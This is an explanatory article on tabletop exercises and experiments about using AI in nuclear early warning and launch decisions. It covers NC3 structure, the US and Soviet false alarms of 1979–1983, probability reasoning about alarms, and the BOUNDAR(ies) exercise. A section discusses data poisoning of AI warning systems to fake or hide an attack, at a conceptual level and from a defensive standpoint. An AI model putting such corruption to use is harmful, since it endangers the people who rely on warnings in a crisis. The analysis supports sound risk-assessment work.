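# Tabletop exercises on AI in nuclear early warning and command decisions

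## Nuclear warning, launch decisions and tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear command is a facilitated discussion in which people play the leaders, advisers or warning officers of a state in crisis and respond to a scenario that unfolds in steps. The AI in the scenario may be a sensor network that reports incoming missiles, software that estimates what a rival intends, or a system that automatically raises alert levels or launches weapons. Think tanks, universities and governments hold these exercises because nobody can rehearse the decision under real conditions and the states that own the real systems keep most details secret.

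The players make decisions within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, communication links, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides, and sends or withholds a launch order. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer that the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, prepared for its own scenario exercises, says that the US system includes more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems by some estimates. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes two requirements for NC3: positive control, which means that the forces can always carry out a genuine order, and negative control, which means that nobody can use a weapon without the president's authorisation. A change that makes launching faster and surer improves positive control but may make negative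 control harder to maintain, which is one reason proposals to add AI are so contentious.

### From detection to a decision

Early warning is the detection and assessment of a possible missile attack, mainly by satellites and radars, before the missiles arrive. Strategic warning is slower work: an assessment, hours to months ahead, that a rival may be preparing to attack. (Saltini and colleagues use "strategic warning" for both, so a reader of their primer will find missile launches under that heading.)

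Hays traces the US sequence through an imagined Russian first strike, starting before any launch. Intelligence reports show Russian mobile missiles dispersing, intruders probe military networks, and US forces raise their readiness on the DEFCON scale, which runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 when nuclear war is imminent or under way. The people reading the sensors therefore already half expect a launch when one is detected.

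Infrared satellites will probably give the first sign of a missile launch, because they detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. Ground radars, such as the one at Clear in Alaska, detect the missile once it rises into view. US practice requires independent sources of both kinds, a rule known as dual phenomenology, because whatever fools one type of sensor is unlikely to fool the other. For example, a glint of sunlight can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor but gives no radar echo. But confirmation takes time, and Hays notes that the satellite signal alone might be enough to wake the president.

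People then have to judge what the signals mean. US Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that combines the data. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the nuclear forces, is responsible for the integrity of the whole warning and assessment system. *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* describes this division of labour. It records the Senate Armed Services Committee's written questioning of Correll, the president's nominee to lead STRATCOM.

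If this scrutiny does not rule out the warning, a series of secure conference calls begins. The calls link the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, STRATCOM and the Pentagon's command centre, and each follows a script. In the early calls, participants assess the data. As the evidence of a launch grows stronger, they move to a missile attack conference, and a final conference is used to oversee the sending of orders. The process can also stop early, as it did in 1979, when a training tape produced a false warning and officers held a threat assessment conference but did not proceed to a missile attack conference.

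The president then has roughly three choices: launch on warning, which means after sensors detect an attack but before it lands; wait for the first detonations; or ride out the whole attack and respond afterwards. The United States deliberately does not say which it would choose. To order a strike, the president proves their identity with a code card and picks from a set of prepared options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase. The command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted message. Crews, always with at least two people working together, check the message before they act.

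Bombers can turn back, but nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile in flight. Submarines at sea would very likely survive a first strike, so a president who waits does not give up the ability to retaliate. Waiting mainly endangers the missiles in fixed silos, along with command posts and communication links, and that risk creates much of the pressure to decide quickly.

Hays estimates that leaders would have 15 to 30 minutes of warning of an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for regional missiles, submarine-launched missiles and hypersonic weapons. Detection, assessment, conference, decision and transmission all have to fit into that time. The leader can think only for as long as the other steps allow, so a few minutes saved or lost in processing sensor data matter more than they might seem to. But Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command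 and Control* that in some crises leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate. Exercise designers therefore have to choose a time frame as well as a scenario, and the time frame can affect how players respond to a machine's advice.

The American case is the best documented, but it only partly applies to other states. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's system as similarly vast and old, and also under a single decision-maker. China's is simpler and has less Cold War hardware to replace, so new technology is easier to install. India and Pakistan each place authority in a collective body under the prime minister. Both concentrate command in fewer sites close to the capital, which raises the risk that one failure disables the whole system. Britain's prime minister writes letters telling submarine captains what to do if all communication is lost. Hays found no public evidence of an American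 equivalent.

### Where AI could enter

Parts of this chain have been automated since the 1950s, when the SAGE air defence network used large computers to process radar data. The early-warning radars that followed filtered cluttered echoes automatically, and by the 1970s US satellites were picking out missile plumes from the background without a human looking at each one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe missile warning as rule-based, with software that identifies a launch and its trajectory by set criteria and passes the result to human operators for validation. Because engineers wrote the rules, an operator can in principle find out which criterion triggered an alarm. This arrangement is usually called "semi-automated detection".

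In machine-learning assessment, a program learns from labelled examples instead of following a rule that someone wrote. It adjusts its internal weights until its answers fit the labels, then classifies new signals by their resemblance to what it has learned. This can pick up patterns that no engineer would have thought to specify, but it also makes an alarm harder to explain. Performance depends on the examples, which cannot include a real large-scale nuclear attack. The distinction matters for reading the exercises because "the computer reports an attack" may describe either a 1970s-type system or a machine-learning one.

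The newer kind could be used in broadly four places. One is sensor processing, where it could separate missiles from clutter. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce the number of false missile tracks. Similar programs could flag a faulty sensor, or compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

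In strategic warning, software could search satellite images, intercepted signals and reports for signs that a rival is preparing to attack. The output is much less certain than the detection of a missile plume, because a claim about intentions can't be confirmed by anything like a radar echo.

Decision-support systems inform the leader more directly. They give a human decision-maker assessments, forecasts or recommendations but do not act themselves. Hays imagines tools that model how a crisis might escalate or how an adversary would react to a given move, much like a wargame run in near real time. The last possible use is targeting advice, in which software reorders the list of targets and response options as new information arrives. Saltini and colleagues stress that these functions feed into one another, so a mistake in the warning data would reach the assessment and then the targeting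 list.

Hays rates predictive maintenance of antennas and communication posts as a low-risk use of AI. Software that decides which information reaches a command centre first is rated medium risk, since it can bias decisions without anyone noticing. The highest-risk uses are strikes without human authorisation and threat assessments by opaque models that reduce the time people have to decide. Hays also accepts that clearer warning data could instead give more people longer to confer. Which effect to expect is still disputed.

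It is hard to establish from public sources how far AI has been integrated into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and published statements disagree. In July 2025 Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that advanced AI was already being integrated into NC3, partly because the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic were working with US nuclear agencies and laboratories. However, testing a model in a laboratory falls far short of installing it in a warning system. Two months later Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. In January 2026 Hays found that the United States had made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points.

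Statements from later in 2026 narrow the gap somewhat. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although AI was entering the cybersecurity of NC3. Salem, in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, reported that STRATCOM's commander, Admiral Correll, has named both NC3 modernisation and the integration of AI among the Pentagon's current tasks, which does not by itself mean that AI is being integrated into NC3. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September, states more directly that integration into nuclear systems is under way. That same month, according to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine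 satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts miss.

Much of the disagreement is probably about where NC3 ends. Mishra and Reiner report that NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack on North America, has a tool called Pathfinder that fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Whether Pathfinder counts as AI in nuclear warning or as AI in an adjacent system depends partly on how NC3 is defined. Most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so a program that the military bought for conventional war can inform a nuclear decision. Shanahan worries most about this indirect route, because leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they receive. On the public record, machine learning is used in peripheral parts of the US system, but nobody has shown it supplying the assessment on which a president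 would decide.

Official policy leaves room for that to change. Since 2022 the United States has promised to keep "a human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France adopted versions of the promise later that year, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. A human who reads a machine's assessment and passes it on would arguably satisfy the wording. The exercises are meant to show what people in that position do with the assessment.

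### How a tabletop exercise works

Nuclear planners used games long before AI was involved, because they had no other way to watch leaders face these choices. The standard example is Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and a ruined world. According to Rautenbach's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game shocked its players and helped turn US policy against the belief that leaders could keep a nuclear war limited once it had begun. It let people watch a simulated war they might have expected to limit escalate out of control, though one game cannot establish that a real crisis would end the same way.

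A tabletop exercise is usually more modest. Suppose six people play a national security council, one as president and the others as ministers, generals and an intelligence chief. The organisers have written a scenario, such as a naval clash between two nuclear powers, and a facilitator presents the opening situation. The organisers then give the players the first inject, which is a new event or piece of information. In this case, satellite pictures show the rival's mobile missiles leaving their bases. The council argues for twenty minutes and must decide its alert posture, meaning how ready its nuclear forces are to be used and who or what may change that readiness. This decision is called a move. In the second inject, a decision-support system estimates a 70 per cent chance of an attack within a day, while human analysts say the evidence is thin, and the council makes another move.

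The facilitator keeps time, answers questions about the scenario and tries not to steer the players. In a 1.5-sided game, only one side has players and the rival's moves are scripted; in a two-sided game, another team plays the rival. In the debrief, the players explain what they did, what they believed at the time and what information changed their minds. This can be the most valuable part of an exercise about trust in machines, because players may make the same move for opposite reasons. A council may raise its alert level because it believed the software, or because it ignored the software and reacted to the pictures.

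A tabletop exercise normally runs once or a few times, with a handful of people who have all heard one another's arguments. If the council follows the machine, nobody can tell whether it would have done the same without one. In experimental wargames, researchers address this by simplifying the rules, playing the same game many times with different people and changing one feature, such as whether the team has AI decision support. Rautenbach says this allows dozens or even hundreds more playthroughs than a traditional wargame. With enough playthroughs, researchers can attribute a difference between the two sets of games to the feature they changed.

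A survey experiment is simpler still. Each respondent reads a short description of a crisis alone, the researchers vary a detail at random, and everyone answers the same questions. Samples can run into the thousands, and researchers can attribute differences between the groups' answers to the detail they varied. But nobody argues with the respondent, and no rival reacts to the answer. Rautenbach, who favours experimental wargames, argues that players who must live with the consequences of their choices behave more like real decision-makers. This is plausible but hard to verify, because there is almost no record of real nuclear decisions to compare with. Shanahan considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient because no simulation can reproduce the entire nuclear command system in a real crisis.

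All these methods are used to look for two kinds of error, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than the evidence warrants, as when a warning officer reports an attack because the screen shows one, although the radars that should confirm it show nothing. Shanahan expects it to be worst under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, conditions typical of the minutes after a missile warning. Algorithm aversion is discounting a machine's output more than the evidence warrants, as when an adviser dismisses an alarm from a well-tested system because software produced it.

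Both definitions depend on the word "warrants". A player who refuses to act on a machine's warning may be showing algorithm aversion or good sense. Observers cannot tell which from the player's behavior alone, because the answer depends on how often the machine gives false alarms and how likely an attack was before the warning.

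## How far a warning deserves to be believed

Probability theory gives a way to work out how much trust an alarm deserves. Call the chance of an attack before any alarm p, or the prior. The detection rate h is the chance that the system raises an alarm when an attack is under way, and the false-alarm rate f is the chance that it raises one when there is no attack. An alarm can then come about in two ways: the system detects a real attack, with probability ph, or it raises an alarm on a quiet night, with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an alarm is genuine is the share of real attacks among all alarms:

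P(attack | alarm) = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of attacks (h = 0.99) and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of nights without one (f = 0.001). These numbers are illustrative, since the real ones are secret. If the prior probability of an attack on any night is 1 in 10,000, ten million nights would include 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. The other 9,999,000 nights would produce 9,999 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of alarms would be genuine. In a crisis with a prior of 5 per cent, the same alarm would mean about a 98 per cent chance of attack.

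An officer who doubts an alarm in peacetime and believes it in a crisis may therefore trust the machine equally in both cases. In an exercise, players usually receive the warning after several injects about mobilisation and fighting, so the organisers have already raised p. Players also know that they are in a nuclear exercise, where an attack is much more likely than on an ordinary night. Those who agree about the machine may still disagree about the rival. The same warning should move a player who starts at 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent, and one who starts at 5 per cent to about 98 per cent.

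The prior and the false-alarm rate must also refer to the same period. If that period is a day, a prior of 1 in 10,000 amounts to nearly a 4 per cent chance of attack each year. This is probably too high for ordinary peacetime, in which case even 9 per cent overstates the chance that the alarm is real.

### What a second source adds

Two sources have independent errors if a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. The errors of a satellite and a radar are close to independent, which is the reason for dual phenomenology. The table shows how further evidence changes the result, assuming the second sensor has the same illustrative error rates as the first.

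| Evidence | Prior of 1 in 10,000 | Prior of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9% | 98% |
| The alarm, and an AI re-reading of the same data that agrees | 10% | 98% |
| The alarm, and a second independent alarm | 99% | over 99.9% |
| The alarm, but an independent sensor detects nothing | 0.1% | 34% |

The AI re-reading adds almost nothing because it uses the same data, including any glint of sunlight that fooled the original software. The table assumes that the AI repeats 90 per cent of the first system's false alarms. If the old software caused most of the mistakes and the AI repeated only half of them, its agreement would raise the probability that the warning is real from 9 per cent to about 16, which is useful but far less than a radar would add.

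A sensor that detects nothing can be as informative as a second alarm, but only if it would have detected a real attack by then. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) made this point about Russia, whose satellites and radars then had such large gaps that their silence could not reassure anyone.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, described how US officers combined satellite and radar evidence. After the first satellite report, coastal radars were expected to detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and northern radars to detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later. Duty officers at four command posts first held a missile display conference. If the commander of NORAD saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers and began steps to protect the forces.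 Only a missile attack conference brought in the president, and none had taken place by October 1980.

From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences. The false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as an alarm, and players in an exercise learn little from a rate unless they know which events were counted.

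STRATCOM's 2011 instruction on missile warning uses dual phenomenology, meaning detection by two different types of sensor, to set the threat level, according to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*. Officers can take lesser precautions on weaker evidence.

### How likely an attack must be before acting

The evidence needed depends on what a false alarm and a missed attack would cost. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, M the cost of failing to act on a real one, and P the chance that the attack is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − P)F, and waiting has an expected cost of P × M. Acting is therefore better when

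P > F / (F + M)

If missing an attack would be 99 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, acting is justified once the chance of attack exceeds 1 per cent. If acting on a false alarm would be 99 times as bad as missing an attack, the threshold is 99 per cent. Starting bomber engines does little harm and might save the aircraft, so a 9 per cent chance of attack could easily justify it, but launching missiles that nobody can recall needs far stronger evidence.

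Even precautions carry risks that are hard to estimate. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert as a threat and start a chain reaction. An official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

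The consequences of launching or waiting are much more contentious. Acting on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. Missing a real attack would add only the loss caused by waiting, because much of the destruction would happen whatever the president did. Critics of launch on warning consider that additional loss small, since submarines would survive to retaliate. US planners gave speed more weight. They marked Soviet command centres and missile bases as "time urgent" targets, and the National Security Archive traces launch on warning to those plans. Bruce Blair, a leading critic of the policy, argued that it created a risk of accidental launch. Some people would also count deterrence, although that is a benefit of being ready to launch and not of launching on a particular night. No calculation settles these disagreements, so two players can accept the same probability and still reasonably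 choose differently.

### The US alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 3 October 1979 William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined a threat assessment call at four in the morning. Odom (1979) reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The radar had tracked a rocket body falling out of orbit. A few weeks earlier another radar had given a "high confidence" report of a decaying space object. Both radars had tracked real objects, but the "high confidence" rating was not the probability of an attack.

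The alarm of 9 November was much larger. A simulated attack from a software test entered NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to President Carter in a memo that Odom (1979) forwarded under the title *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. They received some data directly from the sensors, and working satellites and radars showed no attack.

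Brown wrote that the conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD's formal assessment, so the two figures may refer to different end points. By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president aboard. Brown assured Carter that the nuclear forces had not raised their alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says that missile launch crews received a preliminary warning, which can be true without contradicting Brown. Carter was not reassured. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, he wrote on the memo that this was "a serious mistake" which officials should have reported immediately.

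In March 1980, sensors correctly detected missiles that Soviet submarines had launched from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. An independent sensor could have confirmed the launches, but that would not have strengthened the case that they were an attack, because the doubt was about where the missiles were going.

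On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and the Pentagon's screens began to show an attack too. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers fit no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts' displays showed different attacks.

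Ending the alert took longer. About half an hour passed between the first false display and the end of the threat assessment conference, according to NORAD's chronology in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

The cause was a failed 46-cent chip. To test its lines, NORAD continually sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. SAC's crews started their engines again on 6 June, when engineers recreated the 3 June configuration to find the fault. Screens at SAC and the Pentagon both showed an attack, but they relied on the same faulty source, so their agreement would have been weak evidence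 that the attack was real.

NORAD then changed the test messages. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, describes a separate test centre that would prevent a repeat of the November error. SAC, which had started engines on the basis of a display alone, would now wait for medium or high confidence from NORAD or for direct sensor data.

There is still disagreement about how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had corrected the machine before anything irrevocable happened. In 1985 GAO officials told Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan objected that the same errors could have had worse consequences during a crisis or a Soviet missile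 test. The illustrative calculation supports his objection. With a 5 per cent prior, the chance of attack is still 34 per cent after an alarm if the second sensor detects nothing, and during a missile test the sensors would detect a launch.

Hart and Goldwater also worried that officers might dismiss a real attack. They asked whether officers who were good at recognising stray data could have handled a real attack that began with such data. An exercise with only false alarms cannot test this, because players who dismiss every warning would get a perfect score.

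### Petrov and the Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system Oko reported the launch of an American intercontinental missile, followed by four more. The signals came from sunlight that happened to reflect off high clouds toward the satellite. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the Serpukhov-15 warning centre near Moscow, judged the alarm false and reported it as such. Researchers have since recreated his situation in an experiment.

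Petrov had no authority to launch nuclear weapons, although popular accounts say he refused to launch and single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. His job was to assess the satellite data and report his judgement to his superiors, and the leadership would decide whether to retaliate. Had he reported the alarm as a real attack, he would have removed one safeguard at a tense time, weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. It is unknown whether his superiors would have launched without confirmation from radar.

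The evidence is also weaker than for the American alarms. Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence units, revealed the incident in memoirs in the 1990s. Petrov's reasons come from later interviews, in which he recalled that a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles, that the satellite system was new and not fully trusted, and that ground radars showed nothing. By his account, he made the judgement in a few minutes, but about twenty minutes passed before it was clear that no missiles had arrived. Ground radars could not have detected missiles early in their flight, so at first he relied mainly on the small size of the supposed attack and his doubts about the satellite system.

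That reasoning fits the formula. Five reports from one satellite detecting the same sunlight are not independent alarms. If a real attack would rarely look like five missiles, the relevant h is the chance of seeing that display during an attack, which is much lower than the chance of seeing any alarm at all. But the reasoning depends on guessing correctly how the enemy would attack.

### What organisers have to tell the players

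To score players' trust in a machine, organisers need to tell them its detection and false-alarm rates, the period and type of alarm these rates cover, and the conditions under which they were measured. Experts in some exercises have asked for accuracy figures, but realistic ones would be hard to supply. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026) found that STRATCOM's rules for testing nuclear weapons and the transmission of launch orders did not cover the ways AI systems fail, and called for measures such as false-positive rates and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. Organisers can invent the figures, provided that players know them and the scoring uses the same ones.

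Players also need to know where the data came from. If an AI assessment and a human analyst's report both rely on the same satellite, a council that treats them as two confirmations is overconfident, even if it has read each correctly. Players can make the same mistake by counting radar data separately when a system has already combined it with satellite data.

A statement such as "70 per cent chance of attack" already contains a prior, which is an assumption about how likely an attack was before the warning data arrived. Agahi notes that AI systems may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. In a crisis, players should adjust the figure upwards if the software assumed peacetime, but not if it has already taken the crisis into account, because that would count the crisis twice.

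Organisers should ask players how likely they think an attack is, both before and after the warning, separately from what they decide to do. A president who puts the chance of attack at 98 per cent and still refuses to launch may have believed the warning system completely but set the threshold for launching at 99.9 per cent.

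## Exercises in which experts discounted machine advice

Players trusted human sources more than machine ones in BOUNDAR(ies), one of the few public exercises on AI advice in a nuclear crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the exercise as part of a project sponsored by the US State Department's arms control bureau. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes players' discounting of AI decision support as perhaps the project's most pronounced finding.

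### The BOUNDAR(ies) exercise

Participants played national security advisers to a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. The wider project brought together senior people from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office with AI researchers, particularly those working on AI safety. Technical researchers took part at every stage, including the exercise. Everyone spoke under the Chatham House rule, so the published account does not attribute remarks to named players.

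The organisers gave AI a larger role as the crisis went on. The first round covered the initial integration of AI into the nuclear command system. In the half-round that followed, rivals matched that step and tried to outdo it. In the second round, the separate AI tools fed a single fused stream of data. In the third, that stream fed a decision-support algorithm, and another half-round introduced attacks on the algorithm. The fourth round added targeting to the system.

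Some players who preferred human sources argued that leaders have learned how much to doubt human intelligence reports but not an algorithm's output. They also thought that people, unlike machines, can explain how they reached a judgement. Several others objected that people probably overestimate how accurate such reports are. Players also raised the danger that leaders would trust the machine too much, a tendency researchers have since measured in experiments.

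The distrust made some players willing to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems. Some suggested treating the AI systems as demonstrations, and even telling the rival that the systems were still in development.

Players worried about the rival's software as well as their own. They feared that a state in a hurry would skip testing, and they debated whether to help a rival test its systems properly. Better testing would make an accidental war less likely, but sharing too much about test methods could help the rival build better systems.

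### Why technologists and policymakers distrusted the systems

The AI researchers questioned whether anyone could build the systems in the scenario as the organisers described them. The policymakers were uncomfortable with the same systems because they found them hard to understand. According to Wehsener and colleagues, the policy experts could not tell which systems were realistic. A policymaker might therefore reject a sound system because it was hard to understand, or accept an impossible one because it was clearly described.

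The two groups also used the word "explainability" differently. To AI researchers, it refers to technical methods for examining the data used to build a model, making the model's workings easier to follow, or producing an account of an output afterwards. Policymakers usually meant that an expert could tell them how the model had produced its result. If an adviser asks whether a warning is explainable and an engineer says yes, the adviser may conclude that somebody understands why the software issued the warning, when the engineer meant only that a program can highlight the parts of a satellite image that most affected the result. Wehsener and colleagues expect these different understandings to clash in a real crisis if leaders rely heavily on AI.

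Players wanted testing data for every system the organisers presented. They complained that there were no comprehensive accuracy statistics and that nobody outside the military could see how it tested its systems. They also asked how to tell normal operation from abnormal, and how well the algorithms would handle unusual conditions. These requests were sensible, because nobody can judge how far to believe an alarm without knowing the system's error rates.

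### The fear of poisoned data

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data an AI system depends on, such as the examples it learns from or the live information it receives during a crisis. Players repeatedly asked how they could be certain that their own systems had not been poisoned. They feared this most when leaders relied on one system that fused several sources, perhaps because fusion makes it harder to see which source produced a warning.

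Even a small suspicion of tampering can justify a large discount. With the earlier illustrative error rates, if the chance of attack in a crisis is 5 per cent before an alarm, it is about 98 per cent after one. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that someone has made the system report an attack whatever is happening, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent, and the chance of attack after an alarm falls to 83 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of tampering, it falls to 34 per cent. Good test results from before the crisis do not remove this doubt, because the tampering may have happened later.

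An attacker could also corrupt the data to hide a real attack, which a rival planning one would presumably prefer. A player who fears data poisoning therefore also has reason to doubt the system when it reports no attack. In the exercise, players worried that if the system lacked credibility, policymakers would reject its correct assessments and believe its wrong ones. Some proposed going back to the last trusted datasets after a suspected breach, though others asked whether this was technically feasible. Restoring old datasets would also do little about false information arriving through a live sensor feed.

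### CasX, DialY and what it means to use an output

Players saw little problem with CasX, an algorithm for reducing casualties in an attack. DialY, which analysed the risk that an action would escalate the conflict, was far more controversial. Some players thought it might suit tactical decisions in a conventional war, or would be useful if it suggested ways to reduce the risk of escalation.

Wehsener and colleagues do not explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that casualty estimates are easier to check than estimates of escalation risk. Planners can at least partly check a casualty estimate against population maps, weapon effects and the weather. Escalation risk depends on how a foreign leader will react, and there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from. CasX also helps to carry out a strike that leaders are already considering, whereas a low reading from DialY might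 persuade them to order one.

A technical expert in the exercise pointed out that the safety of an algorithm also depends on what people do with its output. For example, software might identify a column of trucks as mobile missile launchers on their way to firing positions. Analysts can treat this as a hypothesis and look for another source, examine earlier pictures and ask whether the rival has a routine drill that week. Or they may already suspect an attack, consult the software to settle the matter and treat its answer as confirmation. If the software is wrong, analysts who test its answer have probably wasted some time, while those who take it as confirmation have no check left to catch the error.

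The technical players generally found the first use easier to defend. They recommended starting the checks by examining how the model had reached its output, which is one reason they valued interpretability. But this use requires time and some evidence that did not come from the same data, and analysts who investigate only what the software flags will miss whatever it fails to detect.

Players were nevertheless willing to keep many of the systems switched on during the crisis, partly to collect better figures on their accuracy. Some were willing to test a system this way but not comfortable using it. That is a reasonable compromise for software that makes frequent predictions, such as where a rival's ships will be tomorrow, because analysts can soon see how often it is right. It works badly for attack warning. After thirty nights without a false alarm, analysts could be 95 per cent confident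 only that the false-alarm rate was below roughly 10 per cent a night, and they would still not know whether the system could detect a real attack. Leaders who see the output may also find it hard to ignore, even if they agreed beforehand not to use it.

### Whether the players really distrusted machines

Wehsener and colleagues do not establish how large the gap in trust was, and they say that its size needs further study. They report neither the number of players nor any measurements of trust. (The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) reports more than 60 participants for a later scenario exercise.) Wehsener and colleagues also do not describe a comparison in which some players received a warning from software and others received the same warning from a human analyst, so players may have reacted to the warning's content rather than its source.

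Readers cannot reconstruct much of the design either. Wehsener and colleagues refer them for full documentation to an appendix, which contains only scales of possible confidence-building measures. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a guide to how professional military wargames fail, lists an undocumented design as a fault because it can obscure how the rules and data affected players' decisions. It also warns that when players do not know the equipment, the game may end up being about their reaction to it. BOUNDAR(ies) introduced several unfamiliar systems in succession, so some of the distrust may have been a reaction to novelty that would fade with use.

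The presence of AI researchers probably mattered a great deal. Wehsener and colleagues say that the researchers knew the right questions to ask. They add, without saying in which direction, that decision-makers with little technical background would likely have produced very different results. Such a group might have trusted the machines more, because nobody would have brought up poisoned data, or less, because nobody could have answered the members' questions. Weuve and colleagues note that players in roles above their experience tend to concentrate on the level they know. An AI safety researcher playing a national security adviser may therefore spend the crisis asking about testing, which a real adviser might never think to do.

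Players may also doubt a machine because they expect the organisers to make it fail, since few people would design an exercise on the dangers of AI in which the software always worked. In BOUNDAR(ies) they would have been right, because one half-round consisted of attacks on the decision-support system. Players who distrusted the system after that were responding to the scenario, and they might behave differently with a system that had worked for years. According to Weuve and colleagues, players may also change their behaviour if they know who will read the report. An official might not want to be known for trusting a computer about nuclear war, though the Chatham House rule should have reduced that worry.

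An experiment later measured the kind of gap the exercise suggested, though in a much simpler task. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. The cadets then received advice and could change their answers. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that source as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

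The cadets changed their answers about equally often for the algorithm (6.5 per cent of the time) and the human (6.1 per cent), and the difference was not statistically significant. The description of the testing mattered much more. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the source was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. (The paper's summary table gives a higher overall switching rate, 14 per cent, so the comparisons are more useful than the absolute levels.) This suggests that the players in BOUNDAR(ies), who kept asking for test results that they did not get, might also have discounted a human source with an equally unknown record.

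More of the cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, yet they followed its advice as readily as a human's. Tabletop exercises produce mostly talk, so an observer who had only listened to these cadets might have reported a distrust of machines that did not affect their choices.

However, identifying aircraft is very different from making decisions in a nuclear crisis. The cadets worked alone, their mistakes had no serious consequences, and few senior officials resemble people in their early twenties who have had lessons on AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose. Experienced officials might therefore show a gap in a nuclear crisis even though the cadets did not.

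### The "On the Radar" exercises

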